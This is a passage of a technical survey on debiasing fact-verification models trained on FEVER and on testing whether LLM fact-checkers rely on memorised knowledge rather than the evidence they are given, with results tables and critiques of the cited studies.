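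In *ScienceJudge*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) base their synthetic errors on real ones. The task is to check whether the evidence supports each sentence of an AI-written scientific paragraph and, if it doesn't, to say which of four kinds of error the sentence contains. GPT-5.5 described the error in every faulty sentence in the training data, such as a reference to the wrong figure or a finding stated too broadly. A language model then introduced the same errors into supported sentences, one edit at a time.

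They added the results to the training data of Qwen3-VL, a model that reads text and images. The score is the average of macro-F1 and the share of paragraphs with every sentence right:

| Added examples | New paragraphs | Development score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.812 |
| Detailed error patterns | 800 | 0.840 |
| Broader types of edit | 500 | 0.819 |
| Broader types of edit, more examples | 2,500 | 0.818 |
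| Edits in other scientific fields | 800 | 0.816 |

Five times as many examples of the broader edits brought no improvement, while 800 paragraphs with detailed patterns raised the score by almost 3 points. But the differences depend partly on rare labels. Judging by their frequency in the training data, contradictions probably number only about 20 in the development set, so a few sentences can noticeably shift the average.

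The full system, which combines seven models, scored 0.869 on the development set and 0.689 in the official competition, where it came first. Cai and colleagues had used the development set to choose models, compare prompts and tune the voting weights, which probably inflated the development score, though the official test may also have been harder.

Most of these methods are of little use for NEI. CrossAug starts from supported claims and produces only supported and refuted pairs, RACE and COVID-Fact leave the NEI label out, and *SALAD* (2025), which uses a language model to write counterfactuals for entailment, excludes the corresponding neutral label. An edit that leaves the evidence relevant but inconclusive is harder to specify than one that reverses the verdict, such as changing "over 30 days" to "less than 10 days". *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) instead removes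 parts of the evidence.

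## Correcting for artefacts in training or prediction without changing the text

Unlike masking and rewriting, some methods correct for artefacts without changing the claims or evidence. They change how much the verifier learns from each training example, or adjust its output afterwards. Most use a second, deliberately limited model that has learned the artefact, usually a claim-only model. These methods can correct for artefacts involving negations as well as names, and most need no new examples.

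### Reweighting the training examples

*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* proposes a correction for phrases in FEVER claims that give away the label. If "did not" occurs mostly in refuted claims, for example, the method gives more weight to the few supported and NEI claims that contain it, so that the phrase no longer favours any label.

Suppose that 100 training claims contain "did not", of which 80 are refuted, 10 supported and 10 NEI. If each supported and NEI claim counts eight times, the weighted totals are 80, 80 and 80, and the phrase predicts nothing. But a claim contains many phrases, and a weight that balances one may unbalance another, so a program has to search for the best compromise. It gives example *i* the weight 1 + *α*<sub>*i*</sub>, where *α*<sub>*i*</sub> is positive, and chooses the values that minimise

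Σ<sub>*j*</sub> max<sub>*c*</sub> *b*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>*c*</sup> + *λ*‖*α*‖

Here *b*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>*c*</sup> is the weighted share of claims containing phrase *j* that have label *c*. Each phrase contributes its largest label share, which reaches its minimum of one third when the three labels have equal shares. The last term grows with the size of the *α* values, and the constant *λ* sets how strongly it penalises large values. Training then multiplies each example's loss by its weight.

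The weights balanced the phrases almost perfectly. The refuted share of "did not" fell from 0.83 to 0.35, and that of "failed to" from 0.88 to 0.33. Yet BERT's accuracy on the newly written symmetric pairs rose only from 58.3% to 61.6%, while its accuracy on FEVER's supported and refuted claims fell from 86.2% to 84.6%. The gain on the new pairs is about an eighth of the original gap between BERT's accuracy on FEVER and its accuracy on those pairs. Either BERT also uses cues that phrase counts don't capture, or the new pairs are harder for reasons unrelated to give-away phrases.

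### Product of experts

A claim-only model can pick up any cue in the claim, including ones that nobody thought to count. Product of experts, which *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* applies to FEVER, uses such a model during training. For each example, the claim-only model and the main verifier both give a probability to every label. The method adds the logarithms of the two probabilities, which amounts to multiplying them, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

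*p*<sub>combined</sub>(*k*) = *p*<sub>claim</sub>(*k*) × *p*<sub>main</sub>(*k*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *p*<sub>claim</sub>(*j*) × *p*<sub>main</sub>(*j*)

For a correct label *y*, the loss is −ln *p*<sub>combined</sub>(*y*). It updates only the main verifier, while the claim-only model learns from the correct labels through a separate loss. After training, only the main verifier makes predictions.

An example pushes up the main verifier's raw score for the correct label with a strength of 1 − *p*<sub>main</sub>(*y*) in ordinary training and 1 − *p*<sub>combined</sub>(*y*) with product of experts.

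Suppose two claims contain "did not", and the evidence refutes one and supports the other. For both, the claim-only model gives a probability of 0.90 to refuted and 0.05 to each other label. The main verifier, still unsure early in training, gives 0.50 to refuted, 0.30 to supported and 0.20 to NEI. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label gives 0.450, 0.015 and 0.010, which rescale to 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02.

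| Correct label | Push in ordinary training | Push with product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Supported | 0.70 | 0.97 |

The claim-only model already labels the refuted example correctly, so the main verifier learns only a tenth as much from it as it would in ordinary training. The supported example has more influence than usual, and because its wording points to the wrong label, the verifier has to use the evidence to find the right one. If the claim-only model gives each label a probability of one third, the combined probabilities equal the main verifier's, and the example has its ordinary influence on training.

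The same paper offers a simpler alternative, debiased focal loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by (1 − *p*<sub>claim</sub>(*y*))². The refuted example above would keep 1% of its loss and the supported one 90%.

Product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric set from 56.49% to 66.25%, and debiased focal loss raised it to 64.02%. Debiased focal loss lowered accuracy on FEVER by 3 points. The paper reports no such drop for product of experts, but later experiments found one.

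### Keeping in-domain accuracy

Somewhat lower performance on FEVER is to be expected, because its test claims contain the same cues as its training claims. But product of experts also keeps the model from learning much from useful examples, such as refuted claims with "did not", which still show how evidence can contradict a claim. *Mind the Trade-off* examined an entailment model trained with product of experts and found that its drop in in-domain performance came largely from neglecting such examples.

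The paper's own method, confidence regularisation, keeps every example but teaches the verifier to be less certain about the easy ones:

1. Train a teacher, identical in design to the final verifier, in the ordinary way and record the probabilities it gives to each label.
2. Train a claim-only model and record *β*, the probability it gives to the correct label of each example.
3. Raise the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − *β* and rescale them so that they sum to 1.
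4. Train the final verifier to reproduce these softened probabilities.

If the teacher assigns a probability of 0.90 to refuted and 0.05 to each other label, a *β* of 0.9 softens these to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, while a *β* of 0.1 gives 0.87, 0.065 and 0.065. Both targets train the verifier to predict refuted, but the softer one does not train it to be confident when the claim's wording alone is enough to predict the label.

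BERT trained this way scored 86.4% on FEVER, compared with 85.8% after ordinary training, and gained 2.6 points on the symmetric set. Some of that gain may come from using a teacher rather than from the softening. On HANS, an entailment test in which word overlap between sentences is misleading, a teacher without softening accounted for 3.3 points of the method's 8-point gain. The researchers report no such breakdown for FEVER.

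*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* starts from a verifier that has already learned FEVER and trains it further on about 700 symmetric pairs. This extra training raised BERT's accuracy on other symmetric pairs from 74.8% to 87.1%, but its accuracy on FEVER fell from 86.9% to 78.8%. The symmetric pairs have no NEI label, and the verifier partly unlearned a task with three labels while practising one with two. Elastic weight consolidation limits the damage by adding a penalty:

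loss = loss on the new pairs + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*λ*/2) × *F*<sub>*i*</sub> × (*θ*<sub>*i*</sub> − *θ*<sub>*i*</sub>\*)²

Here *θ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the current value of the model's parameter *i*, and *θ*<sub>*i*</sub>\* is its value after training on FEVER. The Fisher information *F*<sub>*i*</sub> estimates how sensitive the model's output on FEVER is to that parameter. For a change of a given size, the penalty is proportional to *F*<sub>*i*</sub>, so the extra training mostly changes parameters that matter little for FEVER. The constant *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

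With the penalty, BERT scored 82.2% on FEVER and 85.1% on the symmetric pairs. It regained 3.4 of the 8 points it had lost on FEVER after extra training, but its score on the symmetric pairs fell by 2 points.

The researchers also tried the simpler option of mixing the 700 pairs into FEVER's training data from the start, which worked surprisingly well and left FEVER accuracy unchanged. They call the improvements modest, which is fair for BERT (79.2% on the symmetric pairs), but RoBERTa rose from 78.3% to 87.0%. Elastic weight consolidation raised RoBERTa to 89.6% but lowered its FEVER accuracy by 3 points, so plain mixing looks like the better choice for the stronger model.

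### Artefacts that nobody has identified

A claim-only model helps only if the artefact is in the claims. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) replaces it with TinyBERT, which reads both the claim and the evidence and has 4 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million. Like IBADR, the method relies on a weak model learning mainly shortcuts, whatever they are.

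They tested the idea on MNLI by categorising 1,000 of TinyBERT's most confident mistakes. TinyBERT wrongly predicted contradiction in 46% of them, and nearly all of those contained a negation. It wrongly predicted entailment in another 51%, mostly where the two sentences shared many words. TinyBERT had thus learned to use two well-known cues, negation and word overlap, without guidance.

*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) has the same aim and also tests on FEVER. Sanh and colleagues describe its weak model as full-sized but trained on only a few thousand examples.

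### Comparing the gains on the symmetric set

The table gives accuracy in percent. The symmetric set has two versions. Each experiment uses ordinary training as its baseline. Learned-mixin is a variant of product of experts in which the model learns when to use the claim-only output.

| Experiment | Base model | Training | FEVER | Symmetric, version 1 | Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
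| *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* | BERT | Ordinary | 86.2 | 58.3 | – |
| | BERT | Reweighting | 84.6 | 61.6 | – |
| *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* | BERT | Ordinary | 86.0 | 56.5 | – |
| | BERT | Debiased focal loss | 83.1 | 64.0 | – |
| | BERT | Product of experts | 86.5 | 66.3 | – |
| *Mind the Trade-off* | BERT-base | Ordinary | 85.8 | 57.9 | 64.4 |
| | BERT-base | Reweighting | 85.5 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
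| | BERT-base | Product of experts | 83.3 | 61.7 | 65.5 |
| | BERT-base | Learned-mixin | 83.1 | 60.4 | 64.9 |
| | BERT-base | Confidence regularisation | 86.4 | 60.5 | 66.2 |
| Sanh and colleagues | BERT-base | Ordinary | 85.6 | 55.1 | – |
| | BERT-base | Product of experts with TinyBERT | 82.0 | 60.0 | – |
| | BERT-base | The same, plus ordinary loss | 85.3 | 57.9 | – |
| *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* | BERT-base | Ordinary | 86.9 | – | 74.8 |
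| | BERT-base | Extra training on symmetric pairs | 78.8 | – | 87.1 |
| | BERT-base | The same, with elastic weight consolidation | 82.2 | – | 85.1 |

Rows are comparable only within one experiment. Some papers don't name the version they used, so their scores are assigned to a version based on the size of the set or the earlier results printed beside them. In *Mind the Trade-off*, the ordinary BERT scored 6.5 points higher on version 2 than on version 1, a larger difference than any correction gained on either. The rows for elastic weight consolidation also differ from the rest because only that method trains on symmetric pairs before being tested on more of them.

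*Mind the Trade-off* gives the fairest comparison, with five runs of each method on the same base model. Product of experts gained 3.8 points on version 1, much less than the 9.8 originally reported, and lost 2.5 on FEVER. Lee and colleagues, comparing it with CrossAug, found a 6.5-point gain. The original FEVER result is in some doubt because Sanh and colleagues quote it as 84.46% instead of 86.46%, which would turn a small gain into a loss of 1.5 points.

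In the same comparison, reweighting, the oldest of these methods, matched or beat every other method on both versions of the symmetric set and lowered the FEVER score by only 0.3 points. Confidence regularisation scored highest on FEVER, as its designers intended. The two methods' scores on the symmetric set are so close that the differences could be due to chance.

Sanh and colleagues gained 4.8 points with TinyBERT as the weak model, about half the gain reported in the original paper. The choice of weak model is the most likely explanation. The symmetric set penalises reliance on the claim's wording, which is what a claim-only model captures, while TinyBERT's shortcuts also include word overlap between claim and evidence. TinyBERT must also have labelled some examples correctly through legitimate use of the evidence, since it reads the evidence and reached 69.4% on FEVER. Product of experts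 does not distinguish such use from shortcuts, so it also reduced what the main verifier learned from those examples, which would explain the loss of 3.6 points on FEVER.

When Sanh and colleagues used a weak model about nine times the size of TinyBERT, the main model's accuracy on MNLI dropped to 28%, which is below chance. They could limit the drop by adding back some of the ordinary training loss, but on FEVER this also removed nearly half of the gain on the symmetric set.

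TinyBERT's 4.8 points are fewer than the original 9.8 but more than the 3.8 that *Mind the Trade-off* obtained with a claim-only model, and its symmetric scores had a standard deviation of 3.3 points between runs. These results don't establish that a claim-only model works better.

### Subtracting the claim-only output

All the methods described so far require retraining the verifier. *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) corrects the verifier's output at prediction time. Its method, CLEVER, runs one model on the claim and evidence and another on the claim alone, then subtracts the second output from the first. The difference is meant to isolate what the evidence contributes.

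Take the claim that Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers, with evidence that he played for the Giants and no other team. The correct label is supported. With these invented scores, the verifier gets it wrong because "did not" pulls it towards refuted:

| Output | Supported | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and evidence | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Claim only | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Difference | 0.9 | −0.1 |

After the subtraction, supported has the higher score. If the evidence is instead that he was the Lakers' point guard for 13 seasons, the first row might be 0.2 and 2.8. The claim-only scores stay the same, so the differences are −0.1 and 0.9, and the label is refuted, which is correct.

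Subtraction can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. If the verifier had detected the contradiction but scored only 0.9 for supported and 1.8 for refuted, the differences would be 0.6 and −0.1, and the claim would be wrongly labelled as supported. This risk is greatest where the claim's wording points to the right label, as it often does in FEVER's own test data.

Xu and colleagues report that CLEVER worked on several datasets, but another team's results are less favourable. Zhang, Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Causal Walk*, ran it on FEVER without the NEI label, on adversarial FEVER claims and on PolitiHop, a set of political claims that need several pieces of evidence. They also made a harder version of PolitiHop by having GPT-4 write misleading sentences to put among the evidence. All figures are accuracies in percent:

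| Model | FEVER | Adversarial FEVER | PolitiHop | PolitiHop, misleading sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.1 | 59.1 | 76.0 | 71.5 |
| CLEVER | 78.7 | 59.9 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
| Causal Walk without its causal adjustment | 87.9 | 60.9 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| Causal Walk | 90.2 | 62.1 | 80.0 | 79.0 |

CLEVER lost 3.5 points on FEVER and gained less than 1 point on the adversarial claims. Nearly all the PolitiHop scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests that the test set has about 200 claims. If so, CLEVER's gain of 1.5 points on the harder version of PolitiHop would amount to about three claims.

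### Artefacts spread over several pieces of evidence

Zhang and colleagues designed Causal Walk for claims like those in PolitiHop. They found a stock sentence, beginning "The post was flagged as part", 85 times in PolitiHop's training data, mostly in examples labelled as refuted. A claim-only model can't learn a cue like that if it appears in the evidence.

Causal Walk treats the claim and each evidence sentence as points in a network. Starting from the claim, it estimates how likely each step to another sentence is, keeps the three most probable paths and predicts a label from them. The method rests on front-door adjustment, a technique for estimating the effect of one thing on another when a hidden factor influences both. The hidden factor here is the annotators' habits, and the technique works through an intermediate step that the hidden factor doesn't touch, for which Zhang and colleagues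 choose the path. For a path *r*, a network *G* and a label *L*, the estimate is

*P*(*L* | do(*G*)) = Σ<sub>*r*</sub> *P*(*r* | *G*) × Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *P*(*L* | *r*, *g*) × *P*(*g*)

The expression do(*G*) means setting the input deliberately instead of observing it. The inner sum averages the prediction for a path over many possible inputs *g*, so that the prediction depends less on incidental features of the actual input. Summing over every input is impossible, so the program uses five typical training examples for each label.

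The assumption that annotators' habits do not affect the path is doubtful, because Causal Walk learns which steps to take from the same labelled data and could learn to go straight to the flagged-post sentence. The adjustment contributed between 1 and 3 points on the tests in the table, and the rest of the improvement over BERT comes from other parts of the design.

Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-4 to build a symmetric version of PolitiHop with only supported and refuted claims. Causal Walk scored 57.0% on it, and three other network-based models, including a version of CLEVER, scored between 51% and 52%, barely better than guessing. The same four models had scored between 87% and 89% on a set of adversarial PolitiHop claims that was not symmetric.

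### Cues outside the weak model's reach

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from the symmetric set, which tests for the same claim-only cues that the methods target. The best evidence for product of experts on other fact-verification test sets is the comparison by Lee and colleagues, in which it gained 1.4 points on adversarial claims and 5.9 on Fool Me Twice. The masking studies tested transfer between FEVER and FNC, so their gains can't be ranked against these.

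*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* includes a broader test, though only on entailment. The researchers trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on 12 other datasets. Product of experts improved accuracy on ten of them, by less than 1 point on eight and by 3.8 points at most, and lowered it slightly on the two drawn from MNLI. The researchers tuned the strength of the correction on labelled examples from each target dataset, so gains are likely to be smaller when no labelled data from the new domain is available.

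The same paper shows that a correction can fail to help with artefacts its weak model does not capture. Product of experts with a hypothesis-only weak model scored 60.4% on HANS, where the misleading cue is word overlap, compared with 61.9% after ordinary training. A weak model based on overlap raised accuracy to 66.3%, and adding the log-probabilities of both weak models to those of the main model raised it to 68.0%. Developers who suspect cues in the evidence could add an evidence-only model in the same way, but the paper's only weak model for FEVER uses the claim.

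Even a cue that the weak model captures may stay in the verifier. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) probes debiased models trained on FEVER, SNLI and MNLI for traces of the artefacts and finds that debiasing makes those traces easier to extract. If the information is still there, later training on new data with the same artefact might teach the verifier to use it again, so the symmetric test is worth repeating after any such update.

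## Language models that answer from memory instead of evidence

Masking, rewriting and reweighting all aim to correct a verifier that has learned patterns specific to one training set. Many systems now skip that training and instead give a large language model (LLM) a claim, some evidence and a description of the labels, and ask for a verdict. Because the LLM isn't fine-tuned on FEVER's labelled claims, it has had little chance to learn that "did not" usually goes with the refuted label, though FEVER has been public since 2018 and may be in its pre-training data.

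The new risk is that a model may rely on parametric knowledge, the information it retains from training, instead of the evidence it is given. An LLM that learned during training who directed *Bullitt* can correctly label the claim about Peter Yates without using the Wikipedia sentence. Accuracy on an ordinary test set can't reveal this, because memory and evidence usually lead to the same label. Telling them apart requires test cases where they lead to different labels.

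The crudest way to check whether a language model is answering from memory is to withhold the evidence, as in a claim-only test. If the model has not been fine-tuned, a high score suggests memory more than training-set artefacts. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) includes such a baseline because the usual benchmarks are older than the models. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) ran one on AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims with evidence from the web. Qwen3-14B correctly labelled 75.3% of the supported and refuted claims without evidence and 84.4% with it.

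They also masked the names in 2,554 claims, again without evidence, and compared the verdicts:

| Qwen3-14B, no evidence | Names shown | Names masked | Always "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.710 | 0.678 | 0.679 |
| Recall, supported claims | 0.421 | 0.131 | 0 |
| Recall, refuted claims | 0.846 | 0.937 | 1 |

Accuracy fell by only 3 points, but the model classified about 240 fewer supported claims correctly and about 160 more refuted ones. It had relied on names to recognise true claims, and without the names it defaulted to "false".

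Some of that loss is unavoidable, since nobody can verify a claim like "[GPE_1] has developed a new vaccine to fight [PERSON_1]", where the tagger mislabelled COVID-19 as a person. Lu and Setiawan therefore repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, whose training text predates nearly all the claims. Its recall on supported claims rose from 0.394 to 0.686 when names were masked. GPT-2-XL is a weak control, because even with the names it was less accurate than always answering "refuted". The drop in Qwen's recall still shows that the model had memorised many of these claims. Another test is needed to find out whether it would use that memory when given evidence.

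### Deleting the sentences a model cites

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, give the verifier a claim and a set of numbered sentences, and ask for a label and the sentences that justify it. They then delete the sentences it cites and ask again, for four rounds of deletion in total. The full evidence supports or refutes every claim, so a verifier that depends on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" (NEI) once the deciding sentences are gone.

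Llama-3.1-8B often keeps its verdict when the sentence supporting it is removed. In one example, the claim is that the rock band Queen formed in London, and the first sentence of the evidence text supports it. With that sentence deleted, the model still answers "supported" and cites the seventh sentence, which doesn't justify the verdict.

Three measures summarise the behaviour. Let *a*<sub>*r*</sub> be the accuracy after *r* rounds of deletion, scored against the original label. An answer of NEI then counts as wrong, so a fall in accuracy is desirable.

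- Immediate sensitivity is 1 − *a*<sub>1</sub>/*a*<sub>0</sub>, the share of the initial accuracy that disappears after the first deletion.
- End-state retention is 1 − *a*<sub>4</sub>/*a*<sub>0</sub>, the share that has disappeared by the last round. Despite the name, a high value means that the model retained few of its verdicts.
- Ideal offset is 1 − (*a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> + *a*<sub>3</sub> + *a*<sub>4</sub>)/4, which is 1 minus the average accuracy after deletion.

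Suppose a verifier starts at 80% accuracy and then scores 40%, 24%, 20% and 16%. Its immediate sensitivity is 1 − 40/80, or 50%. Its end-state retention is 1 − 16/80, or 80%, and its ideal offset is 1 − 0.25, or 75%. Ideal offset ignores the starting accuracy, so a poor verifier gets a misleadingly high score, and one that was wrong about every claim would score 100%.

The next table gives the results on FEVER in percent. The accuracies after deletion follow from the reported measures.

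| Model | Accuracy at start | After 1 deletion | After 4 | Immediate sensitivity | End-state retention | Ideal offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 43.8 | 67.9 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 39.3 | 19.0 | 54.9 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.9 | 32.8 | 13.5 | 60.0 | 83.5 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2 | 27.5 | 3.8 | 67.0 | 95.5 | 85.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 20.1 | 1.3 | 75.2 | 98.3 | 90.7 |

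Llama kept more than half of its accuracy after the first deletion and about a third after the last. GPT-4o-mini, the most accurate of the five with full evidence, kept 45% after the first and 22% after the last. Gemini kept almost none of its verdicts by the last round.

The figures do not fully support Deng and colleagues' conclusion that off-the-shelf LLMs rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence. Four of the five models lost more than half of their accuracy at the first deletion. By the last round, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and the larger Qwen had lost at least 96% of their accuracy on SciFact, Climate-FEVER and Check-COVID (a set of claims about the pandemic).

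A model may also keep its verdict after one deletion because the remaining text still supports it. Wikipedia pages repeat information, and the models cited only 65% to 70% of the sentences that FEVER's annotators had marked, so some deciding sentences probably remained. A model that cites few sentences will therefore look as if it relies on memory, even if it doesn't. This objection applies less to the figures after four rounds, which are fair evidence that Llama and GPT-4o-mini relied on memory on FEVER, where the claims concern popular Wikipedia subjects that an LLM is most likely to remember. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

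### Training on claims with the evidence removed

The same researchers propose a training method, REAL, that uses each FEVER claim twice. The model first sees the claim with all the sentences and learns to give the right label and cite the marked evidence. It then sees the claim with that evidence deleted and learns to answer NEI and cite nothing. The loss for a claim *c* with sentences *S*, marked evidence *E* and label *l* is

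loss = −ln *p*(*l*, *E* | *c*, *S*) − ln *p*(NEI, ∅ | *c*, *S* without *E*)

The second term is large when the model sticks to a verdict that the remaining text can't justify.

FEVER's annotators marked enough sentences to decide each claim, but not every sentence that could decide it. If an unmarked one remained, "not enough information" (NEI) would be the wrong answer to teach. Before training, REAL therefore has GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Qwen2.5-32B each search for further evidence, and adds the sentences that a majority of them select. This step mainly improves the citations. On SciFact, 84.9% of claims received both the right label and a correct citation with this step, compared with 67.4% without it.

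Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on FEVER and tested it on the other three datasets without further training. In the table, "ordinary" means fine-tuning on the same expanded evidence but without the second half of each pair. All figures are percentages.

| Test set | Accuracy, no fine-tuning | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, REAL | Immediate sensitivity, no fine-tuning | Immediate sensitivity, ordinary | Immediate sensitivity, REAL |
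|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 83.1 | 96.1 | 95.7 | 43.8 | 10.8 | 99.1 |
| SciFact | 82.7 | 91.1 | 89.4 | 47.7 | 14.4 | 92.2 |
| Climate-FEVER | 69.4 | 84.8 | 74.9 | 37.1 | 7.7 | 95.6 |
| Check-COVID | 83.1 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 44.7 | 13.1 | 92.6 |

The best result here is that a model trained on Wikipedia text to withdraw its verdict also did so on scientific abstracts. After four deletions, REAL kept almost no verdicts on any of the datasets.

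They also say that this doesn't reduce fact-checking performance, but that is true only in comparison with models that weren't fine-tuned. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, REAL scored 0.4 points lower on FEVER, about 2 lower on SciFact and Check-COVID, and 10 lower on Climate-FEVER. The evidence in Climate-FEVER consists of isolated sentences from several sources, and REAL may have taught the model to answer NEI whenever the evidence is limited. The comparison is also slightly unfair to REAL because the test sets contain no NEI claims, so a model that never answers NEI loses no points for it.

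Ordinary fine-tuning produces such a model because the researchers left FEVER's NEI claims out of training. This undermines their view that parametric knowledge explains the model's low sensitivity, since a model trained only on "supported" and "refuted" will keep choosing between the two whatever is deleted. The model still labelled about 86% of FEVER claims correctly after the first deletion, but RoBERTa reached 79% on the same two labels from the claim's wording alone, so FEVER's old artefacts could account for most of that 86%. Fine-tuning on all three labels would have been a better baseline.

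REAL does not remove those artefacts either. Every claim in its pairs occurs both with a verdict and with NEI, so a claim's wording does not predict whether the evidence settles it. But when the evidence does settle the claim, "did not" still predicts refuted. A REAL-trained model could learn to check that a relevant sentence is present and then take the verdict from the claim's wording. This shortcut would show up on the symmetric test set but not in the deletion test.

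### Invented names

Deletion tests how a model handles missing evidence, whereas renaming keeps the evidence and makes the model's memory useless. Changing names consistently in the claim and the evidence preserves the label, so any drop in accuracy comes from the change of names. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) changes "Bigos is a stew" to "Zorg is a stew", about which a model can have no memorised information, correct or incorrect.

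*MemoReason* (2026) does this for whole documents and makes ten fictitious versions of each. The procedure checks Wikipedia and the web to make sure the new names don't already exist, and a solver picks new numbers and dates that still obey the document's constraints. Some of the questions can't be answered from the document, which makes them equivalent to NEI claims. Both projects test question answering rather than verification.

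The nearest result to verification comes from textual entailment. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023), GPT-3.5's recall was 92.3% with the original names, but fell to 66.5% when they were replaced with rare real names and 55.3% with common ones. Whether one sentence entails another doesn't depend on whom they are about, so a model relying only on the text would have scored the same each time. Recall fell further with common names, perhaps because the model has memorised more about them that conflicts with the sentence. Instructing it to ignore memorised information made little difference.

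Replacing names with tags is a poorer test, because the tags can confuse a model. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) replaced names in eleven benchmarks with tags made of a category and a number, much like overlap-aware tags. GPT-4o mini lost 47 points on a benchmark where the model answers from retrieved documents. Memory can't fully explain that drop if the answer is in the documents, so a drop after tagging doesn't by itself prove that a model had been answering from memory.

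Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, avoid this problem by pre-training small models on text in which a program had replaced names with numbered tags. Unlike BERT in the experiments of Mithun and colleagues, these models had tags in their pre-training data throughout. The team also pre-trained matching models on the original text. After fine-tuning on FEVER, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 93.9 F1 when pre-trained on the tagged text and 84.1 when pre-trained on the original text. Random masking in pre-training brought only marginal gains, so the benefit seems to come from hiding names.

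With retrieved evidence, the gap narrowed to 84.2 against 79.6. The masked model also did better when retrieval had missed the gold evidence (62.7 against 54.3), which Cohen and colleagues count as greater robustness. That result is hard to interpret because, if the scoring keeps FEVER's original labels, a model that relies strictly on its evidence should answer NEI on many of those claims and lose points. The approach also can't be applied to an existing LLM, so using it means training a new one, which is expensive.

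### Small changes to the claim

An LLM that avoids one dataset's artefacts isn't necessarily robust in other ways. In *FACTEVAL*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) altered FEVER's test claims in sixteen ways meant to preserve the label, and left the evidence unchanged. The word-level changes include contractions ("didn't"), numbers written out, synonyms, typos, phonetic spellings, repeated words and shuffled word order. At the character level, they swapped, repeated, inserted or deleted letters, or replaced them with similar-looking accented letters (such as ñ) or digits (as in "5candal").

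They tested Llama3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with instructions only (zero-shot) and with two worked examples per label (few-shot), and the last two also with a request to think step by step. A BERT model fine-tuned on FEVER served for comparison. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Change to the claim | BERT | Llama, zero-shot | Llama, few-shot | Mistral, zero-shot | Mistral, few-shot |
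|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0 | 57.4 | 66.6 | 72.7 | 83.8 |
| Contractions | 81.4 | 47.6 | 63.3 | 70.3 | 81.9 |
| Synonyms | 81.4 | 46.8 | 63.2 | 69.7 | 81.2 |
| Typing errors | 75.0 | 44.2 | 59.0 | 67.0 | 78.2 |
| Swapped letters | 71.9 | 39.1 | 47.6 | 65.7 | 74.6 |
| Shuffled words | 73.2 | 35.7 | 48.7 | 60.3 | 59.9 |
| Accented lookalikes, 50% | 70.9 | 47.5 | 51.2 | 62.6 | 69.7 |
| Digit lookalikes, 50% | 48.7 | 37.5 | 38.2 | 46.6 | 43.0 |

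Gemma performed similarly to Mistral, scoring 77.4% on the original claims and between 50.9% and 75.9% on altered ones, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about whether its better results came from the zero-shot or the few-shot prompt. Even when prompted to think step by step, Mistral fell from 81.1% to 42.7% on the heaviest digit substitution. Adding "and true is true" three times to the end of each claim cut Llama's few-shot accuracy from 66.6% to 41.2%.

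The figures for the mildest changes look wrong. BERT scored between 81.2% and 81.8% after each of six edits, although some, such as repeating a word, can alter any claim, while others, such as expanding "didn't", can alter only the few that contain a contraction. Something common to all the edited files probably caused most of that 12-point drop. The files may have lost their capital letters, as the printed examples of swapped letters have ("liknedin si based in russia"). If so, typing errors lowered the score by closer to 6 points than 19, and swapped letters by closer to 10 than 22.

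Some edits also change the right answer. In a claim that *No Way Out* came out in 1997, swapping characters changed the year to 1979. Llama and Gemma answered "refuted", which is correct for the new claim, but their answers counted as wrong. Shuffling words can also change the right answer, since it may reverse who did what to whom.

The large drops on disguised letters are more credible, and in the printed examples the models often change their answer to "not enough information" (NEI). When "Annie" was spelt in lookalike characters, Mistral and Gemma switched to NEI on the claim that *Annie* is the title of a work. This weakness matters where people disguise words to evade moderation. Adding altered claims to BERT's training data raised its accuracy on the heaviest digit substitution from 48.7% to 77.1% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary claims by 1 point. Adding worked examples of altered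 claims to Mistral's prompt improved results on a few kinds of alteration but worsened them on most others.

### When memory helps a fact-checker

Whether a model should use its memory depends on the task. In strict verification, a verdict that the evidence doesn't justify is a mistake, even if the verdict is true. But an editor deciding whether to print a claim may prefer a model that uses its memory to notice when the evidence is wrong.

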